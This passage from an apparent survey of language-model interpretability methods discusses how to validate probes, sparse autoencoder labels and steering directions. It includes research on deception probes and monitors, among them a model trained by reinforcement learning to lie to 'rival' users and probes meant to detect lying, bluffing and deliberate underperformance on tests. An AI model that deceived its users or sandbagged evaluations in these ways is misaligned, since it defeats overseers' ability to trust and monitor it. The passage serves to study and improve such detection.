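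Voita and Titov found real cases of this using Hewitt and Liang's data. On ELMo's embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%), but the description length was shorter for parts of speech, at 173 kilobits against 302. The description length was shorter for parts of speech with all ten probe designs they tried, while accuracy was higher for the random labels with eight. On the first layer after the embeddings, the gap in description length grew, with 96 kilobits for parts of speech and 515 for the random labels.

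Description length also helps distinguish trained networks from random ones. In another experiment, a probe for parts of speech scored 97.8% on a trained layer and 95.7% on a random one, but the labels took 192 kilobits to send with the trained layer and 294 with the random one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description length for probing. Like selectivity, though, description length measures how easily a probe finds a pattern, and a pattern that is easy to find may still have the wrong name.

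### Text-only predictors

The model computes its activations from the text, so a readout may reflect only which words the text contains. Stories about despair, for example, tend to contain words like "hopeless", which a simple word count can find. The usual check is to train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels as the probe. This classifier typically counts how often each word occurs in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts, a scheme known as TF-IDF.

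*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that an emotion probe reading layer 11 picked the right emotion 63.6% of the time. Chance was 10%, and a probe with shuffled labels got 10.6%. A predictor based on word counts got 54.6%, and a probe on the embeddings, before the first layer, got 54.5%. The layers of the network therefore account for about nine of the 54 points by which the probe beats chance.

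For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them, the gap can be even smaller. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts detected sycophantic responses from Gemma 3 12B with an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions. The probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, word counts scored lower, at 0.88 and 0.84, and the probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than word counts.

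Activations help more when meaning depends on how words combine, as in sentiment, where "not bad" is praise. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a readout from activations reached an AUROC of 0.97 on sentiment, compared with 0.83 for word counts. So BERT's failure to beat its random copies on sentiment probably reflects that model and that way of averaging activations, and newer models may well beat theirs.

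Researchers should try several text-only predictors and compare the probe with the best. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests a probe for unsafe prompts against single words, pairs of words, short sequences of characters, and prompt length. Length deserves its own test because if the unsafe prompts in a dataset happen to be longer, any readout that grows with length will appear to detect danger. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes other surface features, such as whether a question mentions a year, and reports the probe's accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline.

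The comparison should include text unlike the training data, since words that predict the label in one dataset may not predict it in another. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained both a probe and a word-count classifier on synthetic conversations, then tested them on other datasets, where the word-count classifier did significantly worse than the probe.

The baseline should also be given all the text the model has processed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene or stay silent beat the text baseline only modestly before the model had reasoned in writing, and by a lot afterwards. The researchers conclude that reasoning adds information about the decision. That is plausible, but the baseline was given only the prompt, and a classifier that was also given the written reasoning might have done about as well as the probes, which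 would then add little. The study did choose the best layer using only training data, a precaution many readouts need because picking the layer with the highest test score can inflate the result by chance.

The model's own output probabilities are another simple baseline for a probe that is supposed to predict behaviour. They are available with every answer and already summarise much of what the model computed. A separate label for a "confidence" direction is not justified if the direction can't predict behaviour better than the probability of the chosen option does.

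### What the readout adds

Comparing two accuracies can mislead, because two predictors with the same accuracy may be right about different cases. A better measure is incremental explained variance. Explained variance, written R², is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. A value of 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average, and 1 means that it is always exactly right. The increment is

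ΔR² = R² of the baseline and the readout together − R² of the baseline alone.

Suppose 100 test sentences are half true and half false, and a word-count classifier labels 90 of them correctly. Probe A also gets 90 right, and its answers match the classifier's on 98 sentences. Probe B gets 80 right, and its answers match the classifier's on 74. The classifier and both probes answer "true" for half the sentences, so the correlation between any two sets of answers, including the correct ones, is the share that match minus the share that differ. The classifier's answers therefore correlate 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 with the correct answers and explain 0.80² = 0.64 of their variance.

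For two predictors together, the formula is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For probe A, these are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.96, which gives 0.653.

| | Accuracy | R² alone | R² with word counts | ΔR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 90% | 0.64 | | |
| Probe A | 90% | 0.64 | 0.653 | 0.013 |
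| Probe B | 80% | 0.36 | 0.701 | 0.061 |

Probe A is more accurate than probe B on its own, but it adds almost nothing to the word counts because it nearly always gives the same answer as they do. Probe B adds more than four times as much, so choosing by accuracy alone would select the wrong probe.

The researcher has to compute both values of R² on new data, because adding any predictor, even random numbers, tends to improve the fit to the training data. A combination can also do worse than one of its parts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* combines probes with language models used as classifiers. Many of the combinations beat either method alone, which suggests that the methods pick up different information, but combining the probe with a small prompted model gave much worse results than the probe alone.

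A small improvement over a simpler predictor doesn't refute a label. A real representation of despair would also respond to stories full of the word "hopeless", and on those stories it would predict despair little better than a word count. Researchers can address this by testing it on stories that express despair without such words, or use the words without expressing despair. A large improvement can also mislead if the simpler predictor was weak. In principle, another program could compute any property that a model computes from text, so the result always depends on which simpler predictors the researcher tried.

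### Labels written by language models

Sparse autoencoders can produce tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to name, so researchers have language models write the labels. They score each label by showing a model only the label and measuring how well it guesses which new passages activate the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores differ between trained and random networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. In one control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

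In the largest model, label scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for the control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model, and earlier work on single-layer models also found a clear difference. So the scores can sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones, but a high average score is not enough to show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

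Many features in random networks seem to respond to single tokens. A label like "the word 'file'" is accurate and easy to check, so it scores well, even though the feature has little to do with learning. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as we would expect if the features were becoming more abstract, but stayed low in random models. They concluded that the usual scores can miss this difference, not that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

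*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The best partly randomised autoencoder scored about as well as a fully trained one on labels (0.87 against 0.90), on finding concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The paper also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200, although they explained 71% of the variance.

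The comparison is weaker evidence against trained autoencoders than it sounds. In the version that came closest to them on labels, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could still add a perpendicular component of up to 0.6 of the direction's length. The stricter version, in which training could affect which inputs activated a feature only by adjusting a threshold, did much worse on labels, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

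Label scores also depend on how researchers produce them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varies the texts, the sample of passages, the model that writes the label and the wording of the label, and finds that such choices account for most of the variation in scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that the scores rarely differ to a statistically significant degree between autoencoder designs.

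*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes checking whether a feature reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 got high label scores but did not reappear, so this check catches a failure that the scores miss. A feature that reappears could still respond to just one token, so before accepting a label such as "deception", researchers should also check whether a short list of words predicts the feature's activity equally well.

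## Separating the named concept from others that share its labels

A readout can beat random networks, word counts and the model's own output probabilities and still have the wrong name. Beating them shows only that the readout contains information they lack. That information may be about a different concept that was present in every example the researcher labelled as a case of the named one.

### Reverse inference

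Neuroscientists know this problem from brain scans. Activity in a brain region doesn't establish that a mental process is taking place, even if the region is often active during that process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called inferring the process from the activity "reverse inference" and described an epidemic of it. In one example, researchers found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

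The conclusion doesn't follow, because other processes may activate the same region. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out that learning, surprise and attention also activate it. Many papers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of cognitive conflict until, as *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts, researchers found that physical or mental effort could produce the same activity without conflict.

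Reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to calculate how much:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity),

where

P(activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process).

P(process) is the probability we gave the process before seeing the scan. Poldrack applied the formula to Broca's area, which is best known for its role in language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8.5%). If we start with a probability of 0.5 that a task involves language, activity in the area raises it to 0.69. If we start at 0.2, it rises only to 0.36. In both cases the odds grow by a factor of 2.3, which by convention counts as weak evidence.

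The same formula applies to a model's readouts if we replace "activity" with "a high readout". Suppose a "fear" readout is high for 90% of frightening stories and 5% of recipes. A high readout then multiplies the odds of a frightening story over a recipe by 18. But if the readout is also high for 60% of stories about pleasant surprises, it multiplies the odds of a frightening story over a pleasant surprise by only 1.5. A test set without surprises would not reveal this.

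Reverse inference is still a good source of hypotheses. In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish its weak use, suggesting hypotheses worth testing, from its strong use, justifying the acceptance of one. An unexpectedly high "fear" readout is a good reason to investigate, but a researcher who concludes from it that the model represents fear is relying on the strong use and needs to know what else raises the readout.

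### One probe with two names

Jayabahu built a game in which two names fit a probe's training data equally well. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to give allies the true value and rivals the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt changes which letter stands for which value from trial to trial.

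| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, flag set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, flag set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, flag set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, flag set to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one researcher trains a "truth" probe on ally trials, and another trains a "prescribed answer" probe on the same trials. Both use the same activations, labels and training procedure, so their probes have the same weights and differ only in name. This is label aliasing, where two candidate labels agree on every training example, so no one can tell from the data which one the probe learned.

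The names make opposite predictions about rival trials. The AUROC for truth is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 gets a higher readout than a random trial with bit 0. For the prescribed answer, the positive cases are the rival trials with bit 0, so the AUROC is the chance that a trial with bit 0 gets the higher readout. In any pair, one trial or the other is higher (a tie counts as half for each), so

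AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 have readouts of 2 and 5, and two with bit 0 have readouts of 4 and 7. Pairing each bit-1 trial with each bit-0 trial gives four pairs, and the bit-1 trial has the higher readout in only one, 5 against 4. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. The two sum to 1 for any model and any layer because the two labels are opposite on every rival trial.

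Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and the model then lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials scored an average of 0.006 for truth on rival trials over three training runs, and so, by the equation above, 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on ally and rival trials together with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same rival trials in all three runs, so the activations still contained the truth. An overseer who saw only the first probe's score for truth might instead conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

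The second probe cannot simply be the first with its sign reversed, because that would have ruined the readout on ally trials. A linear probe also could not recover the true bit from only the prescribed answer and who is asking. It would have to weight the prescribed answer positively for allies and negatively for rivals, but a linear probe gives each input a fixed weight. The probe from the mixed training must therefore use some further information about the bit.

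"Truth" can still be the right name for a probe trained on ally trials, despite label aliasing. In two other models, which had learned through reinforcement learning to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Even in the lying Gemma model, they ranked rival trials correctly in earlier layers and reversed the ranking only in later ones.

Jayabahu acknowledges several limits to the comparison. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350), and without a comparison at equal size we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 in that version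 before rising to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models tested there lied to rivals reliably. The study also doesn't establish whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Mixed training requires labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often want to compare a readout across prompts or stages of training. They can either refit the probe, training a new one for each condition, or freeze it, training it once and applying it unchanged.

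Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, using 15 instructions about what to tell rivals. The frozen probe was fitted under one instruction and tested on the other 14. Its AUROC for truth on rival trials never fell below 0.875, while probes refitted to the ally trials for each instruction scored between 0.080 and 1.000. Taken alone, the low refitted scores would suggest that some wordings had made the model suppress the truth. With one of the instructions, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both were applied to the same activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes.

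The model's behaviour didn't explain the refitted scores either. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals almost equally often, 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Frozen probes can fail too: when Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the original game to the version with queues, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000. The refitted score shows that a linear readout of the label exists in the new condition, but not whether the old readout still works. Operators need the frozen score to check this, because a monitor in use is normally frozen. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores.

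### Correctness and the model's own preferences

Probes for correctness have a rival explanation that applies far beyond this game. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that directions named "correctness" or "safety" actually follow how probable the model finds each answer. They define an answer's mass as the total probability of all the texts that lead to it. Suppose a model can respond to a maths problem with three texts that end in 12, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, or with one text that ends in 15, with a probability of 0.30. The most probable single text gives 15, but 12 has the greater mass, 0.45 against 0.30. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated mass from the scores of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options. This measure is close to the token probability that was the strongest rival explanation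 on the claim sheet for "confidence".

When a competent model can answer a question, the correct answer usually also has the most probability mass, so the two labels are hard to tell apart. The team separated them by training probes to predict correctness on two kinds of answer pair. In aligned pairs, the correct answer had more mass than the wrong one, and in conflicting pairs it had less. The team then used both kinds of probe to choose answers to the same new questions, testing four Qwen and Gemma models on three sets of questions about science, social bias and safety. In all 12 combinations of model and question set, the probes trained on aligned pairs did better than a baseline that picks the answer with the most probable wording, and those trained on conflicting pairs did worse.

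A probe that had learned correctness should have worked after either kind of training, so the result counts against calling these probes correctness probes. It doesn't show that the models lack a separate representation of correctness. The correct answer always has more mass in the aligned pairs and less mass in the conflicting pairs, so neither training set can separate correctness from mass. The missing comparison is a probe trained on both kinds of pair together, like Jayabahu's mixed probe. If it picked out correct answers whether or not the model favoured them, the activations would contain information about correctness beyond answer mass.

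The reversal was weaker when models wrote out their reasoning. A small Qwen model generated 128 solutions to each of 188 grade-school maths questions, and each probe picked one solution per question. The probe trained on aligned pairs picked a correct solution for 78.7% of the questions, and the one trained on conflicting pairs for 70.7%, a difference of 15 questions. A probe that ranked solutions only by how little mass their answers had would probably have picked rare and mostly wrong ones, so answer mass can't be the whole explanation here.

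Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which had more mass. On science questions with four options, such a probe for Qwen2.5 7B chose the correct answer 78.0% of the time, against 50.0% for the baseline. So a probe can look like a correctness detector without having been trained on any correct answers. But the wrong answer with more mass is often also the more plausible one, so a direction for plausibility could produce the same result.

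The steering vector was the difference of means between correct and wrong answers. Adding it to the activations of Gemma 3 4B raised the log-probability of the answer the model already favoured more than that of the other answer, even when the favoured answer was wrong. This happened on both the social-bias and safety questions, and it is hard to reconcile with a vector that represents correctness.

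The vector came entirely from aligned questions, though, so again correctness and mass could not be told apart in the data. A vector that merely made the model more decisive would also favour whichever answer was already ahead. The steering result covers one small model, and most of the study's other experiments used fixed lists of options, so it remains untested whether the account extends to larger models and open-ended answers.

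Jayabahu's mixed probe also limits this account. The lying Gemma model put more probability on the false answer in every rival trial, but the probe still ranked the trials perfectly by the true bit. A direction trained with truth labels can therefore track something other than the answer the model prefers, at least when the prompt states the fact.

### Crossing the concept with its rivals

These studies suggest a general design. The researcher lists the rival concepts that fit the training labels, then builds test cases in which the named concept and each rival vary independently. For two yes-or-no properties, this gives four kinds of case, or cells. Suppose a "correctness" readout has these averages:

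| | Model favours the answer | Model favours another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 9 | 5 |
| Answer is wrong | 7 | 3 |

Across the full table, correctness raises the average readout by 2, from 5 to 7, while being favoured by the model raises it by 4, from 4 to 8. A researcher who tested only correct answers that the model favours and wrong answers that it doesn't would get averages of 9 and 3, and could mistake the whole gap of 6 for an effect of correctness. Among answers with only one of the two properties, the correct ones average 5 and the wrong ones 7, so the readout is higher for the wrong answers. "Correctness" is therefore a poor name for the readout, although correctness does have some effect on it.

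Before this test, the researcher should fix the readout's layer, position, weights, sign and any cut-off, because a probe refitted to each cell could adapt to whatever distinguishes the examples there. If the fixed readout fails, the researcher can train a new one on all four cells, but must treat it as a new candidate and test it on fresh cases.

Some disagreeing cases are easy to write. A "fear" direction may respond to dangerous situations, so its test set should include calm people in danger and frightened people who are safe. Other cases depend on how the model behaves, and Jayabahu gives a way to estimate how many trials they require. Many deception probes learn to distinguish an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive. If the two instructions appear equally often, and the situation is one where obeying the second means lying, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied"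 agree at a rate of

½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive].

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% of the time when told to deceive, so the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agreed on about 78.5% of trials. At that rate, a researcher would need about 116 trials to find 25 where the labels disagree. If the labels agreed 99% of the time, the researcher would need about 2,500. If the model always obeys, the labels never disagree, and the researcher has to change the task or the instructions.

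Passing a crossed test rules out only the rival concepts that the researcher thought to include, so it is a good idea to ask a sceptic to list the rivals to test.

### Deception probes by type

Even after the obvious rival concepts are ruled out, one name may cover several things that need different readouts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this for deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They inserted the same factual statements as a model's response after either an honest or a deceptive instruction, and trained probes to tell which instruction the model had been given. They then applied the probes to ten datasets of responses that Gemma 2 9B had written itself, with deception ranging from outright lies to deliberately poor performance on tests.

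A standard probe, trained with a general instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person, had an average AUROC of 0.689 across the ten datasets, with scores from 0.374 to 0.984. The team also wrote instructions for specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Part of that last gain is probably luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. But the probe that scored highest on one half of a dataset also scored highest on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance.

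The types of deception are less distinct than their names suggest. Sixteen probes, each trained for one type, were tested on artificial datasets for each type. Eight ranked among the top three probes on the dataset for their own type, compared with three expected by chance. Several of these datasets were easy for many of the probes. Across the evaluation data, the readouts for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, white lies and false alarms correlated strongly with one another, so the same direction may account for all six.

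The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores among 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive. This is plausible, but in the training data an intent to deceive coincides with an instruction to deceive, and a probe that detected the instruction instead would also depend heavily on its wording. Jayabahu tried a similar method on the secret-bit game, with inserted responses that couldn't be lies because they stated no value. The probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new wordings and games.

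An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests another rival concept. They prompted a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson responsible for protecting the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes. The model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to lie outright did not. The team suggests that the standard probe may respond when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. If so, it would be measuring departure from the assigned role. A crossed test could separate this departure from lying by including both honest and dishonest answers from roles that call for honesty and from roles that call for lying.

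### A statistical test of discriminant validity

A crossed test still needs a rule for deciding whether a readout follows the named concept more closely than its rival. Coston (2026) offers one in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Coston's examples are scores for law-school admissions and criminal justice, but a probe's output has the same form, so the method could also apply to readouts.

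The researcher uses Platt scaling to convert the frozen score into two sets of probabilities, one for the intended label and one for the rival. This method fits an S-shaped curve for each label on separate data. The researcher then measures the prediction error, or loss, for both labels on every test example. If the predicted probability of the correct value is 0.8 for the intended label and 0.6 for the rival, the losses are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The loss is 0.29 lower for the intended label, so this example favours it over the rival.

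A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks these differences by size, then tests the hypothesis that the score predicts the rival at least as well as the intended label. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence of discriminant validity, but failing to reject it is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

Coston tested a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and earlier grades. An extension of the method compared three measures of success with one rival label at a time. The model passed when the rival was gender but failed when it was race, which was the best predicted of the four labels for 91% of students.

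That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data coded race as white or non-white and 93% of the students were white. A score with no information would therefore give every student a 93% chance of being white. For the students who were white, its loss would be lower than that of a coin-flip prediction about whether their grades were above the median. Coston argues that the scaling makes the losses comparable, but it can't remove this advantage. The failure is probably still real for this model, since its AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common a label is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

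For readouts, the remedy is to use all four cells of a crossed design in equal numbers, so that each label is true half the time. Testing only the cells where the labels disagree would not work with this method. The labels are exact opposites there, as truth and the prescribed answer are on rival trials, and Platt scaling can reverse a score's direction, so the readout would predict both labels equally well whatever it tracked. With all four cells, a readout that tracks only the rival concept predicts the rival well and the named concept at chance.

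Each additional rival also gives the readout another chance to pass by luck. Coston adjusts for this with Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests and relaxes the threshold step by step for the rest. COMPAS, a score that predicts re-arrest, had a p-value of 0.0255 with race as the rival. This would have passed if race had been the only rival, but age was a second one, so the threshold was 0.025 and the result was inconclusive.

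## Testing whether the model uses the variable

A readout can beat every baseline and pass every crossed test even when the variable it reads has no effect on what the model does, because activations carry a lot of information that later layers don't use. To find out whether a variable affects behaviour, a researcher has to change it while the model runs and compare the output with that of an unmodified run.

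### Three interventions

Let h be an activation and w a direction of length 1, so that the readout is w·h, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and the number α sets the dose:

h′ = h + αw.

Removal, also called projecting out, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Interchange needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the model on both, then gives the base activation the source's readout:

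h′ = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)w.

Suppose w is (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (5, 5) and the source activation is (1, 3). The base readout is 7 and the source readout is 3.

| Intervention | New activation | New readout | What a change in behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, α = 5 | (8, 9) | 12 | Pushing along the direction can move the behaviour. |
| Removal | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | The ordinary behaviour depended on something along the direction. |
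| Interchange | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | Swapping this one value is enough to change the output. |

Steering can work on a variable that the model doesn't normally rely on, as with the "valence" direction in a maze task. Removing the variable tests that reliance more directly, but setting the readout to zero may move it far outside its usual range, as it would if ordinary readouts lie between 40 and 60. The researcher can instead set the readout to its average, m, with h′ = h − (w·h − m)w. Interchange uses only readouts that real inputs produce, although the new readout and the rest of the base activation may never occur together.

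Interchange also allows very specific predictions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that adds two-digit numbers, perhaps by keeping track of whether to carry a one. The base input is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. If a direction holds the carry, replacing its value on the base input with its value on the source should make the model answer 81 instead of 91. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. Causal abstraction is the general theory of comparing a system with a simpler algorithm in this way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that researchers have also applied the theory to weather patterns and human brains.

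### Controls for steering

Any large enough change to the activations will alter the output, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with random directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 4,000 factual questions, six times each, and let them reply "I don't know". They then steered the models along a direction for "unknown". On questions where a model had given different wrong answers and never the right one, abstention rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction.

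The same control weakened a more exciting result, in which steering seemed to help Llama retrieve facts. On questions where Llama's main answer was wrong but another attempt was right, steering corrected 11% of the answers, while a random direction corrected 6%. There were only 71 such questions, so the difference is about four answers. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the pushes only switched the model between answers that were nearly tied.

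Random directions usually have the same length as the tested one, but equal lengths can disturb a model by very different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at an equal side effect, which they measured on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For one sentence, the side effect is

K = Σ p₀(v) ln[p₀(v) / p₁(v)],

where p₀(v) and p₁(v) are the probabilities of the next token v without and with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. The researcher averages K over the sentences. If steering changes two equally likely tokens to 60% and 40%, K is about 0.02, and if it changes nothing, K is 0. Equal disturbance on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disturbance elsewhere, so it is worth testing a few unrelated abilities directly, such as arithmetic.

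The dose should also be similar in size to differences that occur naturally. Suppose the average readout is 4 higher for frightening stories than for calm ones. Adding 4 moves a calm story to about the level typical of frightening ones, while adding 40 creates a state that no story produces. Researchers often set the dose as a percentage of the activation's length, which makes layers comparable but doesn't show how the dose compares with this gap.

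An average effect can hide examples that move the wrong way. A mean rise of 10 points could come from 80% of examples rising by 15 and 20% falling by 10. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) describes earlier experiments in which steering had no effect or the opposite effect on some examples. In Braun's tests on Llama 2 7B, an older model, steering was more reliable when the differences in activations between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. The mean alone doesn't show that a direction works in every case the name covers.

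Finally, behaviour should change in the way the variable's name implies. More words on the topic are weak evidence of this. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied models' final output step to their intermediate activations and measured how often it already gave the right word. Across 24 pairs of answer classes and five models, this measure predicted how strongly steering could raise the probability of a chosen word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. This is probably because the output step is roughly linear, so adding a direction also adds a preference for particular words.

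A "fear" direction that makes a model write "afraid" more often may only promote that word. The label would have better support if the direction also made the model choose safer options in a task that never mentions emotions.

### Probing and steering directions

Researchers often find a direction by training a probe and then steer with the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment tested whether the direction that reads a concept best also changes it best. They compared a family of directions,

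w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ measures how much activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and ∝ means that only the direction matters, not the length. A small λ gives a direction suited to probing, because it discounts entries that vary a lot for other reasons. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means.

Suppose two entries are each higher by 1 on average for true sentences than for false ones. Within each class, the entries vary independently, with a variance of 9 for the first and 1 for the second. With λ = 0, the probe's direction is (1/9, 1), so it relies mostly on the less noisy second entry. The difference of means is (1, 1). Steering along the probe's direction changes the first entry only one-ninth as much as the second, although both differ equally between true and false sentences.

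For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. When side effects were equal, the best truthfulness probe changed the models' preference for true answers 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. The best directions for probing and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

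The exact direction that steered best varied more. For sentiment, an in-between direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used the same kind of text. The results cover only directions calculated with this formula, so probes trained in other ways could behave differently.

If steering along a probe's direction has little effect, that is poor evidence that the model ignores the concept. A strong effect from steering with the difference-of-means vector doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers should report which vector each test used, since "the truth direction" may refer to two quite different vectors.

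### Amnesic probing and the Othello board

In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg turned removal into a general method called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and projected out its direction. They then trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process until linear probes could no longer find the property. For k perpendicular directions, the full removal is

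h′ = h − (w₁·h)w₁ − … − (w_k·h)w_k.

The team then measured how much worse BERT became at filling in missing words, and compared this with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. How accurately a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much BERT depended on it. The experiment confirmed that a probe can easily find information that is of little use to the model.

Repeated removal can delete too much, because each pass removes whatever helped the probe, including information that merely coincides with the labels. For example, "the" is always a determiner, so removing information about parts of speech may also remove information about which word the model is reading. If the model then does worse, it may have been relying on the word's identity rather than its part of speech. Removing random directions is a weak control for this, since they contain little information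 about either. A stricter control is to remove the directions for a rival concept and check whether the damage differs in the way we would expect from the concepts' names.

The Othello model described earlier allowed an unusually good test of content, because the rules of the game determine which moves the model should predict for a given board. Li and colleagues edited the model's activations until their probes classified a chosen square as holding a stone of the other colour. The model's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the edited board, even for boards that no legal game could produce. A general disturbance to the activations would be unlikely to produce this match.

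Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes to flip squares in the model's internal board. After a change of labels made linear probes work, Nanda and colleagues could flip a square by adding a direction to the model's activations. The finding that the model uses the board held up, but the evidence that it stored the board nonlinearly was a result of how the squares had been labeled.

### Dormant pathways

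Interchange can create an effect that doesn't exist in the unmodified model. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described how this happens, and *Parasite Features* summarises their argument. Suppose an activation has two entries, and later layers ignore the first but push the answer towards "yes" whenever the second is positive. In one model, the first entry is −1 for the base and 1 for the source, while the second is always 0, so the second is dormant and the model must get its answers some other way. In another model, both entries are −1 for the base and 1 for the source.

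| Direction of the swap | Dormant second entry | Active second entry |
|---|---|---|
| First entry only | (1, 0), no push | (1, −1), no push |
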